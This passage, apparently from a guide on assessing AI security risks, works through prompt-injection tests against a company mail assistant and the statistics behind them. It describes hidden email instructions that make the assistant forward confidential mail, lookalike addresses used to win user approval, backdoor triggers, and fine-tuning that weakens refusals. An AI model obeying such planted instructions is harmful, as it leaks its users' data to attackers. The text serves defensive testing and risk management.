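A test can show that a control fails even when the attack does not succeed. If a filter lets a hostile email through and the model ignores it, nothing has leaked, but the team can no longer use the filter to justify a low risk rating. The team also has to revise any other entries that rely on the same filter. Majumdar and colleagues recommend a formal process for reassessing the risks of the whole system each time a weakness is found in a model.

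Test results can also change the impact rating. If testers find that the assistant has access to ten years of archived mail instead of just the current inbox, a single successful attack would do far more harm. Testers should therefore report results for each attacker goal separately, as CAISI advises.

### No successes in 200 attempts

The team starts with a fixed test of 200 known attacks, and all of them fail. To compare this with the rating, it needs to convert a success rate per attempt into a chance over 20 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

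1 − (1 − p)^k

One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The observed rate is zero, but that doesn't mean p is zero. If p were 0.5 per cent, 200 attempts would still all fail more than a third of the time. The team therefore asks how large p could be before a clean run became implausible. By convention, it looks for the value at which 200 failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

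(1 − p)^200 = 0.05

The solution, about 3/200 or 1.5 per cent, is the 95 per cent upper bound. The same reasoning gives an upper bound of about 3/n whenever n attempts all fail and n is above about 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

At a success rate of 1.5 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.985^20, or about 26 per cent. That is in the medium band, so the test hasn't shown that the likelihood is low. To show that, the team would need to establish that the success rate is below about 0.53 per cent per attempt, which would take about 570 attempts with no successes, or about 900 with one. The rating can stay at low for now, but the register should mark it as unconfirmed.

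Doctors face the same problem with rare complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 reminder aimed mainly at surgeons, responded to claims that a series of operations had caused no deaths. A complication that is absent from one series can still occur in the next. When a study reports no cases of a harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long.

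A tester who reads only the mail assistant's replies could miss a message in its sent folder. If the assistant keeps notes, an instruction planted on Monday might not cause a leak until Friday, after the test has ended. The rule of three accounts only for chance in the sample, so it can't correct for either mistake.

Results from small tests are much less certain. In the Oulu experiment, attacks on one model succeeded in 2 of 25 conversations, and Lempinen and colleagues calculate a plausible range of 2 to 25 per cent for the success rate. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be anywhere from 33 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

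### Twelve successes in 200

Next, a tester studies the filter and writes 200 new emails to get past it. Twelve of them make the assistant forward a confidential message, a success rate of 6 per cent. At that rate, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is about 71 per cent (1 − 0.94^20), so the team changes the rating to high. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, since even the 95 per cent lower bound of about 3.5 per cent per attempt gives a 51 per cent probability over 20 attempts.

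Combining the two tests would understate the risk, because the company has no reason to expect an attacker who takes half his emails from an old list that the filter already blocks. The combined result is twelve successes in 400 attempts, or 3 per cent. That gives about a 46 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, which would return the rating to medium.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that depends on a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues and under what conditions the attacker works. They consider two rates comparable only if the underlying quantities are comparable and each test measures its own quantity accurately.

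A published comparison of two jailbreaking methods reported success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. For the first method, the experimenters generated 392 responses to each harmful request and selected the most promising one. For the second, they generated a single response. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison can't establish which method is better.

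Chouldechova and colleagues then sent unaltered harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model and sampled 50 responses to each at a high randomness setting. At least one response succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88 per cent, although a different judge scored it. Much of an elaborate attack's apparent strength can therefore come from repeated attempts.

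The same confusion could arise inside the company. One report might give the adaptive result as 6 per cent and another as 71 per cent, and both would be right, so the register should always give the number of attempts alongside the rate.

### When attempts aren't independent

The formula is correct only if every attempt has the same chance of success and no attempt affects another. Real attackers break both conditions because they learn from earlier attempts. If a reply from the assistant reveals that it reads attachments, the attacker puts his next instruction in an attachment. Once he finds a wording that works, he can reuse it or sell it. Later attempts then have a better chance than the first, and the formula understates the risk.

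The formula can also overstate the attacker's chance of success. Suppose the tester's 200 emails were ten wordings sent 20 times each. One wording worked 12 times and the other nine never did, so the average is still 6 per cent. An attacker who picked one of the ten at random and sent it 20 times would have only a 10 per cent chance of success, because he would probably pick a useless one. If he sent each wording twice, his chance would be 84 per cent. The team can distinguish these cases only if the tester records which emails worked.

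Targets differ as well. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a way to allow for this when predicting the effect of many attempts from a smaller test. They assume that each target has its own chance of giving way and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Their preferred estimate is:

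share broken after N attempts = 1 − (1 − share broken after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

The test gives the number of attempts, n, and the share of targets broken after n attempts. The researchers fit α to the pattern of successes. A small α means that many targets almost never break, so the share broken rises only slowly with extra attempts.

Suppose the company sets up 50 test mailboxes with different contents and settings. After 20 attempts on each, the tester has broken into 40 per cent of them, and the fitted α is 0.4. The estimated share broken into after 200 attempts on each is 1 − 0.6 × (20/200)^0.4, or about 76 per cent. If all the mailboxes were equally vulnerable, it would be above 99 per cent.

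With 100 attempts on each target, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.3 or 1.7 percentage points (their paper gives both figures). A simpler method was off by 12 points. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini was weaker than another on the first try but stronger by the fifteenth. Their method accounts for differences between targets, but it treats each attempt as independent, so it doesn't account for an attacker who learns from earlier attempts. The simple formula is good enough as a common scale for the register, as long as nobody reads the result as a forecast.

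### Why many model weaknesses have no patch

When a tester breaks into ordinary software, the developers can often block the attack by correcting the faulty code. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that this probably won't work for instructions hidden in an AI system's input.

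In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text it has received, whether from the developer or a stranger. Filters, special training and markers around outside text can make an attack harder, but the model doesn't enforce the distinction they add. David C therefore calls the model "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection.

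Sinha and colleagues similarly note that more than a decade of research has made little progress against altered images that fool image classifiers. They add that conventional security has comparable problems. Engineers have no general fix for Spectre, a class of processor flaws, or for the insecure protocol that routes traffic between the internet's networks, so they patch known attacks, make new ones harder to carry out and add layers of defence.

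Sinha and colleagues recommend recording such a weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate vulnerability. The company's register would then have an entry for hidden instructions in mail, with the twelve successful emails listed beneath it. The team can close those twelve one by one while the main entry stays open.

These arguments concern the model, and a weakness in the model doesn't have to become a weakness in the system. If the mail software can't send to outside addresses, no wording will make the assistant do so. Sinha and colleagues accept that, with the right controls, engineers can build a secure system from insecure components, and David C also prefers limits outside the model. The lack of a patch is mainly a reason to put the control outside the model.

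### Fix, limit the damage or restrict use

The company can repair the calendar flaw in the usual way, by putting invitations through the same checks as mail. The filter is harder to fix. Developers could train it to recognise the twelve emails and perhaps some similar ones, but David C warns against relying on lists of known bad content.

A second option is to accept that the model can be fooled and limit the damage. The company could deny the assistant access to mail marked confidential, or require the user's approval for messages to outside addresses. It could also monitor failed tool calls. David C expects attackers to need several tries to perfect an attack, so these failures can give an early warning. With the same model, blocking the attacker after five attempts instead of 20 would cut his chance of success from 71 to 27 per cent.

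The company could also restrict what the assistant does. David C quotes a rule from social media that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then summarise it but couldn't search the inbox or send anything. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". David C suggests that the task may not suit a language model if the remaining risk is still intolerable.

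The company chooses to require user approval before the assistant sends anything outside. The mail software shows the user the recipient and the full text and waits for a click. Because the software enforces this rule, a hidden instruction can't switch it off, but an attacker can still use one to try to deceive the user into clicking.

### Testing the fix

Majumdar and colleagues consider red teaming performative unless the organisation tracks the findings, acts on them and checks that the fixes cause no new problems.

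The tester first repeats the old attack, sending each of the twelve successful emails ten times. All 120 attempts fail. This shows that the fix stops those emails, but it gives little evidence about others, because the developers knew which emails they had to stop.

She then attacks the fix. Volunteers act as busy employees, and she writes 200 new emails designed to get their approval. Some use an address that differs from a real supplier's by one letter. Others make the assistant describe the outgoing message as a routine reply to an auditor. Three times, a volunteer clicks "approve" and a confidential message goes out.

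Three successes in 200 attempts is 1.5 per cent an attempt, or about a 26 per cent chance of at least one success over 20 attempts, so the best estimate is now medium. The rule of three works only for zero successes, so the team instead finds the success rate p at which three or fewer successes in 200 attempts would happen only 5 per cent of the time. This upper bound is about 3.8 per cent an attempt, or 54 per cent over 20 attempts, which is still high.

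The choice of method matters with so few successes. A common textbook approximation, which adds a margin based on the normal curve, gives an upper bound of only 2.9 per cent. That would put the result at about 45 per cent, safely in the medium band. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) points out that the usual approximations can't be applied when there are no events, and that medical studies often leave out the interval then. An exact calculation avoids both problems. If the tester made another 200 attempts and had three more successes, the exact upper bound would fall to about 45 per cent, and the team could record medium with more confidence.

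The evidence that the fix helped is stronger, because a drop from twelve successes to three or fewer would happen less than 2 per cent of the time if the fix had made no difference. This assumes that the two tests were equally demanding, so the second test should use the same tester, or one with similar skill, with the same number of attempts and the same knowledge of the defences.

The scoring also has to be consistent before and after the fix. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge distorts such a comparison. Attacks actually succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge scores 80 per cent of the responses from each correctly. Because it makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, the measured success rates are 46 and 60 per cent. A judge that often mistook a draft awaiting approval for a sent message would make the company's fix look worse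 than it is. The tester avoids this by counting only messages that arrive in her outside mailbox.

In the last part of the retest, the team gives the assistant 200 harmless tasks and compares the share it completes with the share before the fix. The team also counts how often the software requests approval. Someone who sees forty requests a day will soon stop reading them, and the rate from a short test with attentive volunteers would then be too optimistic. The team could reduce the requests by exempting suppliers the user has written to before, but this would change the control, so the tester would have to attack it again.

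The history of the entry now looks like this:

| Stage | Successes | Rate per attempt | Chance over 20 attempts | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification phase | No test | Unknown | Unknown | Low, because a filter exists |
| Fixed test | 0 in 200 | Upper bound 1.5% | Upper bound 26% | Low, unconfirmed |
| Adaptive test | 12 in 200 | 6% | 71% | High |
| Retest with user approval | 3 in 200 | 1.5%, upper bound 3.8% | 26%, upper bound 54% | Medium, provisional |

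### From a success rate to an accepted risk

The 26 per cent is the chance that an attacker who makes 20 attempts succeeds. The chance that the company will lose confidential mail this year also depends on who attacks and how often.

Suppose two organisations use the same assistant and get the same test result. A small furniture maker has a one in ten chance of facing one campaign of 20 emails in a year, so its yearly chance of a leak by this route is 2.6 per cent. A law firm that handles corporate takeovers faces ten such campaigns a year. If the campaigns are independent, the firm's yearly chance of a leak is 1 − 0.74^10, or about 95 per cent.

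The number of campaigns is much harder to estimate than the success rate. Mail logs record only the attacks that somebody recognised, and reports of incidents elsewhere may not apply to the company. Attackers may also be less skilled than the tester, or more persistent. The team should therefore record the two estimates separately in the register instead of multiplying them into one precise-looking number. If a wave of similar attacks hits comparable companies, the team can then raise the frequency estimate without repeating the test.

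The risk owner uses both estimates to decide whether to accept the residual risk. David C insists that risk owners must understand that prompt injection will remain a residual risk and that no product can remove it completely. An owner who believes the filter has solved the problem hasn't meaningfully accepted the remaining risk, because she doesn't know it exists.

The operations director's decision needs its own line in the register, with what could still happen, the evidence for the rating, the conditions, her name and an expiry date. She might accept the provisional medium rating for most staff for three months, provided that user approval stays on, the security team reviews failed tool calls every day and the tester completes another 200 attempts. She might refuse it for the legal department, where one forwarded contract could cost more than the assistant saves in a year. In that case,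 the assistant can still summarise the department's mail, but the company removes its ability to send any.

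## Do the two phases together find more than either alone?

Two ways of searching for flaws find more together only if they miss different things. Suppose that the online shop's system has 100 flaws, that the identification phase finds 36 of them, and that testers working without a list would find 40. The total is:

found by either = found on paper + found by attack − found by both

If the two searches are independent, about 14 flaws turn up in both and the shop learns of 62 in total. But if the testers attack only what is on the list, the total can't rise above 36, however skilled they are. They would still learn which of the 36 an attacker could use.

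### What threat modelling misses

The figure of 36 per cent comes from an experiment in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015). In it, 57 students in the last year of a master's in computer science used STRIDE to analyse an online newspaper system. The system came from a research project with European news publishers and had about 50 pages of documentation. The students worked in teams, mostly of four, and had three lectures, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home.

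The researchers judged whether each reported threat was correct. They also went through STRIDE's published catalogue of threats, decided which entries applied to the system and counted those that each team had overlooked. This gave two measures:

precision = correct threats ÷ (correct + incorrect threats)

recall = correct threats ÷ (correct + overlooked threats)

The table shows the results for the ten teams of the first two years:

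| | Correct | Incorrect | Overlooked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 21.1 | 4.9 | 38.7 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Team with the highest recall | 53 | 15 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Team with the lowest recall | 8 | 7 | 52 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

In the third year, 16 students analysed a version that already had login and access controls. Their average precision was 0.76 and their average recall 0.31.

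A threat on a typical team's list was therefore probably valid, but a threat's absence from the list was very weak evidence that it was invalid. One exceptional team pulls up the average, and the other nine averaged only 29 per cent. The teams could choose which part of the system to analyse, but that doesn't explain the spread, because three teams that chose the same part found 25, 63 and 96 per cent of the threats.

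Teams that spent more hours didn't find more correct threats. The students rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty, and the researchers had the impression that the students didn't realise how much they had missed. An assessor's confidence in a finished list of threats is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete.

The participants were students, and professionals might do better. Nobody attacked the system, so a threat counted as correct if the researchers found it realistic. A threat missing from the catalogue couldn't count as overlooked, so recall against everything an attacker might try could be even lower. But the researchers didn't rate the threats by risk, and some of the overlooked ones may have been trivial.

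The exercise did improve the students' thinking about controls. Before using STRIDE, the four third-year teams had to write security requirements for logging in, and all of them assumed that some kind of login existed. Afterwards they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, expiring sessions and monitoring of login attempts. Threat modelling can fill such a gap while the system is still a design and a tester has nothing to attack.

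Catalogues of known attacks can be incomplete too. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) examined 89 attack scenarios, partly to see what MITRE ATLAS lacked in its early days. Fifteen came from ATLAS, 14 from research papers and 60 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Of the 60, only 13 involved any tactic or technique from ATLAS or from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. After the researchers merged similar reports, eight remained, none of which ATLAS described.

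This is weaker evidence against the catalogue than it first appears. The researchers could describe all eight incidents using techniques already in the two catalogues, so ATLAS was missing only the cases, not the methods. Some of the eight weren't attacks on AI systems. In one, thieves took $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund run by software on a blockchain. In another, fraudsters cloned a company director's voice to rob a bank. The number of case studies in ATLAS has also more than doubled since then, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

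### What testing misses

A test gives no information about an attack that nobody tried. Testers with little time tend to repeat whatever works, as the crowdworkers did in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. Feffer and colleagues also point out a gap in automated tests that use one language model to attack another. The program that judges the replies has often been trained on existing collections of offensive text, so it recognises only certain kinds of offensive reply and can miss attacks that succeed in other ways.

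Some attacks are too slow to test many times. Suppose the shop sorts incoming mail with a small model that it retrains every week on recent emails. To test poisoning, a tester has to plant emails, wait for the next training run and see how the model sorts. At one attempt a week, 300 attempts, the number the shop allows for testing hidden instructions, would take almost six years. She could train several copies at once, but the shop would have to pay for each.

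Testing can be even harder if someone has already poisoned the model. In a backdoor attack, the planted examples train the model to misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is three words in sequence from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and a tester who doesn't know it has almost no chance of guessing it. The threat is easy to identify on paper, because any customer can add emails to the shop's training data and nobody checks them. But the shop can't tell from this whether somebody has already poisoned the data.

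A tester who concentrates on the model can also miss faults in the supply chain. Tidjon and Khomh searched popular machine learning projects for reported vulnerabilities. The most common were denial of service and buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. The researchers traced the most severe vulnerabilities to outside software the projects relied on, including log4j, a common package for keeping logs, and pickle, a Python tool for saving and loading data.

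The shop's tester could send hundreds of emails without reaching a flaw in one of the system's software packages. An assessor who lists every package and its version can check the list against a public vulnerability database in minutes. A tester can then find out whether an outsider can reach the flaw in this system, which the database doesn't show.

### Comparisons on ordinary software

The closest direct comparison of search methods concerns medical records software without any AI. Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013), in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, extended a 2011 study by Austin and Williams from two systems to three. They searched each system in four ways:

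- Exploratory manual penetration testing: a tester attacks without a fixed plan.
- Systematic manual penetration testing: a tester works through a plan written beforehand.
- Automated penetration testing: a program attacks the running system.
- Static analysis: a program reads the source code without running it.

No method found every type of vulnerability, and the methods found mostly different vulnerabilities. Systematic manual testing found the most design flaws, and static analysis found the most coding errors. Automated testing found the most vulnerabilities per hour, counting only the time the researchers spent reviewing possible vulnerabilities and not the time spent setting up the tools. The researchers recommend using at least systematic manual testing and static analysis.

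These results support combining methods that work differently. They are less direct evidence for combining the two phases, because static analysis looks for mistakes in finished code, while threat modelling looks for ways to misuse a design. Since nobody knew how many vulnerabilities the systems contained, the study couldn't measure how many all four methods had missed.

*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on another medical records system. Static analysis again did well and found the most vulnerabilities, but the paper reports that exploratory manual testing found more severe ones. A team that chose a method only by the number of findings would have chosen the wrong one for its worst problems.

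*CORAL* (Erdogan, 2015), a doctoral thesis at the University of Oslo, presents a method that identifies and rates risks, then turns selected ones into tests. Erdogan and two colleagues tried it on two functions of a web application for managing employees' shares and share options. The client had already paid for penetration tests, so it could compare a two-phase assessment with testing alone. CORAL identified 21 risks, 16 of which the earlier tests had found. According to the client, the method missed no relevant risk in those two functions.

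The five additional risks favour the two-phase method, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The researchers were evaluating their own method and, for confidentiality reasons, couldn't see the earlier reports. They don't say how much time the earlier testers had. The 21 risks are those the assessors identified, whether or not a later test confirmed a vulnerability behind them.

Erdogan, Seehusen and colleagues made the opposite comparison, between a paper assessment alone and one followed by testing, in two case studies published in 2015. They assessed a financial web application and a mobile financial application, tested both and revised their risk models. In each case, testing revealed vulnerabilities that the paper phase had missed. For the web application, these changed the likelihood ratings. The researchers conclude that the revised models were more accurate. That is plausible,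 but they had no independent measure of accuracy, and a model corrected using test results will naturally fit those results better.

None of these four studies concerned an AI system, and none compared matched teams that did one phase with teams that did both. In a controlled comparison, the organisers could plant flaws in an AI system and give every team that system and the same number of hours. They would randomly assign some teams to threat modelling, others to attack and the rest to a combination of the two. Because the organisers would know which flaws they had planted, they could count the ones each team missed as well as the ones it found.

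Such an experiment would need many teams because assessors vary so much. A common rule for comparing two groups is:

teams per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²

In the STRIDE study, recall had a standard deviation of 0.25. With that much variation, the organisers would need about 25 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, such as 0.4 versus 0.6. If each group had only two or three teams, one good team could easily decide the result.

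### Does a list guide testers or narrow their view?

The case for identifying threats first is that testers can't try everything. Erdogan argues that a system has too many possible inputs and paths through its code, and testers have too little time and money, so they should start with the worst risks. The CORAL case study provides some evidence that this works. The client chose to test every risk that the assessors had rated 6 or higher on a scale of 1 to 9. The researchers then tested the others too, for comparison:

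| | Rated 6 or higher | Rated below 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 11 | 10 |
| Test cases | 18 | 13 |
| Vulnerabilities of medium severity | 4 | 0 |
| Vulnerabilities of low severity | 7 | 2 |

The client would have found 11 vulnerabilities (85 per cent), including all four of medium severity, by running 18 of the tests (58 per cent). Eighteen tests chosen at random would have found seven or eight on average, if each vulnerability showed up in only one test. But this was one application with 13 vulnerabilities, none of high severity, so the result doesn't show how well the ratings identify such flaws.

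Considering risk early also changes which threats people find on paper. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared threat analyses that considered risk first with ones that considered it last, in an industrial case study. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in more detail whether an attack was feasible. The others found more medium and low-priority threats and finished early. Because the researchers found no difference in the rate at which the two groups discovered high-priority threats, part of the first group's advantage may come from working longer.

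The objection is that a list steers testers towards threats that the people who wrote it already had in mind. Leaving a threat off the list is worse than ranking it too low, because it then gets no test rather than a late one. If the shop's list is mostly about hidden instructions, a tester may spend three weeks rewording emails and never look at the program that opens attachments. The severe vulnerabilities that Elder and colleagues found through exploratory testing partly support this objection. However, Austin and colleagues found more vulnerabilities through systematic than exploratory testing, so a plan doesn't always make testers less effective.

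A team can keep the list and still leave room for surprises by reserving some time for open-ended testing. Suppose the shop has 20 days of testing. One tester spends 14 days working through the list, and another spends six days attacking the system without having seen it. The second tester will probably repeat some of the first one's work, but this overlap is useful. If the first finds 12 flaws and the second finds eight, with four in common, the team can estimate how many there are altogether:

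estimated total = 12 × 8 ÷ 4 = 24

Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The testers have found 16 different flaws between them, which suggests that about eight remain. The formula assumes that the testers work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both will find the easy ones, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low, which makes eight closer to a minimum.

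The second tester's findings also belong in the threat model. If all four flaws that only she found involve attachments, the data flow diagram may have no arrow for attachments. The team can then add one, go through the STRIDE categories for it, and may find more threats. Otherwise, the next threat list will have the same gap, and the team will again need a tester to notice it.

The companies that develop the most capable AI models don't commit in their published safety policies to feeding red-team findings into their risk models, which describe how a danger could lead to harm. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks in which 12 companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks, using 65 criteria scored from 0 to 100 per cent. On the criterion for this commitment, all 12 scored 10 per cent or less.

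The companies did no better on open-ended searches for kinds of risk that nobody had thought of, scoring from 0 to 10 per cent. Amazon and the technology company G42 indicated that red teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA indicated that it may test for "emerging risks", but none described a process for finding them.

These scores rate written frameworks, and a company may do more than its framework promises. Feffer and colleagues report that in some of the exercises they studied, including Microsoft's on Bing Chat and OpenAI's on GPT-4, the first results helped determine which risks to investigate next. Stelling and colleagues also chose demanding criteria, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and graded the frameworks before Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026. Their finding still matters to outsiders, who can't hold a company to a practice it never committed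 to.

### Is red teaming security theatre?

Security theatre makes people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues argue that AI red teaming comes close to this when companies or officials present it as an answer to every risk.

Their argument starts with how red teaming is defined. A US executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, mentioned red teaming eight times and described it as a structured effort to find flaws. The order did not specify which flaws testers should look for, who should take part, or how they should report and manage the risks they find. Two companies could therefore both claim to have red-teamed a model even if one had hired specialists for six months and the other had given crowdworkers an hour.

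Outsiders often can't tell which of these happened. Feffer and colleagues studied six exercises. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three, and released the full set of 38,961 attacks in only one. Some had good reasons for secrecy, because details of an attack on a public model could help criminals. But a reader who learns only that testing took place can't judge what it covered or whether anyone fixed the problems.

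The criticism is mainly of the claims people make for red teaming. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use it effectively in private, and they consider the term useful for a broad group of activities. Tests can lead to improvements, as they did for NVIDIA's research assistant.

An assessment on paper can also be done just for show. A company could fill a register with plausible threats, mark each control "present" and never test one. Doing both phases makes an empty exercise easier to detect, provided that readers can see the results. They can compare the threats with the tests and ask why, for example, nobody tested the defences against the most serious threat. If the company says publicly only that it completed both phases, the second phase adds nothing to the public evidence.

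Good paperwork might also fail to reduce harm. Stelling and colleagues write that companies could substantially improve safety by adopting one another's best commitments, on the assumption that better frameworks are associated with lower risk. Researchers can't test that assumption with the grades alone. They would have to follow the companies for years and compare their scores with the incidents that occurred, adjusting for how many people use each product and how openly each company reports its failures.

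### Probabilistic risk assessment

Some engineers want to replace ratings such as "medium" with calculated probabilities. In probabilistic risk assessment, a method long used for nuclear power stations, they break each path to an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply these probabilities. They then add the probabilities of all the paths that lead to the same harm, allowing for any overlap.

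For one path to a false refund of more than fifty euros, the shop's estimates for the coming year might be:

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| A fraudster runs a campaign of hostile emails | 0.4 |
| At least one email gets past the filter | 0.3 |
| The agent requests the refund | 0.2 |
| The clerk approves it | 0.5 |

The product is 0.012, or a 1.2 per cent chance in the year. Halving any one of the four numbers halves the result, so the owner can add a control at whichever step is cheapest to improve.

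If the estimates are poor, the result is less precise than it looks. If each number could be half or twice the shop's estimate, the result could be anywhere from 0.075 to 19.2 per cent, a 256-fold range. An engineer can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of many similar pumps. The shop has few records of fraudsters, and fraudsters change what they do when they see a control. They may also find a wording that gets past both the filter and the clerk, so the chances of getting past each can rise together.

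Erdogan's method contains a small calculation of this kind. In one threat scenario, a malicious user alters a request to the share application to reach a function he shouldn't be able to use. The assessors estimated that such a user would successfully alter and send the request 20 to 50 times a year and that the application would receive it in 80 per cent of cases, which gives 16 to 40 incidents a year. The inputs came from public security databases, published work and expert judgement, so the result is only as reliable as those sources.

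Probabilistic assessment works better alongside the two phases than in place of them. The identification phase supplies the steps and paths, and tests can replace some of the guesses with measurements. The shop could measure how often emails get past the filter, how often the agent then requests a refund and how often the clerk approves it, but testing can't measure how many fraudsters will try. The total leaves out any path that nobody has identified, so the missed threats in the STRIDE study are a problem for this method too. An assessor who finds 36 per cent of the threats can calculate the risk from those threats carefully and still report a total that is far too low.

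Outsiders don't yet have the numbers to check such a calculation for the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state the probability and severity of the greatest risk they will accept. None of the 12 companies had published probability or severity scores for the risks in its models.

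## Why is the assessment repeated, and what should trigger it?

A test result applies to one version of a system, used in one way and attacked with the methods known at the time. In the mail assistant example, the operations director accepted the remaining risk for three months. If the company gives the assistant a new tool in the second week, the test she relied on no longer covers the system.

An assessment can go out of date when the model, the system around it, the way people use it or attackers' methods change. These changes affect different parts of the register, so a team that knows what has changed can often avoid starting again.

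The team can find the affected parts only if it knows what each result depended on. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends versioning security evaluations, because model and prompt updates can alter behaviour even when the application's code doesn't change. The shop could record the model version, system prompt, filter, tools and attack set beside each result. When one of them changes, the team can search the register for results that relied on the old version and mark them out of date.

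### Changes in the model

When the model version changes, every result that depended on the old model's responses is out of date. In the shop, these results include the success rate of hidden instructions and any entry that credits the model with ignoring an email that the filter missed. The test of the payment software stays valid because the tester sent requests directly to the software, without going through the model.

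*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each version was asked whether 1,000 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50 to 76. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called nearly all 1,000 composite, so the fall reflects a change in how it answered more than a loss of skill at arithmetic. It had also stopped writing out the reasoning steps the prompt asked for.

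These weren't security tests, and GPT-4 also became less likely to answer sensitive questions, which may have made it safer. But some controls depend on a model following instructions. Suppose the shop's prompt requires the model to label any reply that mentions money, and the software holds labelled replies for a clerk. If a new version often omits the label, those replies would go straight to customers.

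Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 and tested them with 330 forbidden requests. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on common datasets with no harmful purpose also weakened both models' safeguards, though less. The researchers suggest that the models may have partly forgotten their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful works against training it to refuse.

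Those models are now old, and the tests measured compliance with harmful requests instead of resistance to hidden instructions, so the size of the effect in a current agent is uncertain. The shop still shouldn't assume that its supplier's safety results apply to a model it has fine-tuned on old customer emails. It would also need to add entries to its register, because the emails might contain planted examples or personal details that the model could repeat.

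### Changes in the system

A new tool, permission, prompt or data source can change what an attack achieves. Suppose the shop lets its agent issue discount vouchers. The tester's 300 emails all aimed at refunds, and she counted successes in the refund ledger, so her results contain no evidence about vouchers, even though the model and the filter are the same. The impact rating for hidden instructions is also out of date, because an attacker can now take vouchers as well as money.

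For this reason, Ghosh and colleagues want teams to evaluate a model inside the agent that will use it, even if its developer has already tested it in isolation.

Some of these changes involve no engineering. The shop rated the threat from an edited returns policy as low because only its own staff could open the folder. If a manager shares the folder with an outside marketing agency, that reasoning no longer holds.

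### Changes in use

Majumdar and colleagues observe that people often use a finished system differently from how its developers expected, which can create new ways to attack it. Register entries that rest on assumptions about customers, staff and sums of money are the most likely to become inaccurate as a result.

The shop's tester measured how many false refund requests the clerk caught on two ordinary days. In the week before Christmas, the clerk may have three times as many requests to review, and she will probably miss more of the false ones. If the shop starts selling cameras for €2,000 alongside phone cases for €30, fraud becomes more profitable, so the team should revisit likelihood and impact. If it starts selling in Poland, its tests in English and Portuguese are weak evidence about emails in Polish.

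### Changes in attackers' methods

A result can also go out of date while the system stays the same, because attacks improve. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find prompt injections. In a copy of Dziemian and colleagues' contest, human testers and GPT-Red attacked the same model, GPT-5.1, in the same scenarios. The humans succeeded in 13 per cent of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84 per cent. In Nasr and colleagues' earlier contest, people had done better than the automated attacker.

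OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so the shop's fraudster can't use it. But if a team rated an attack unlikely because no human tester could make it work, it should reconsider that rating once criminals can get comparable tools.

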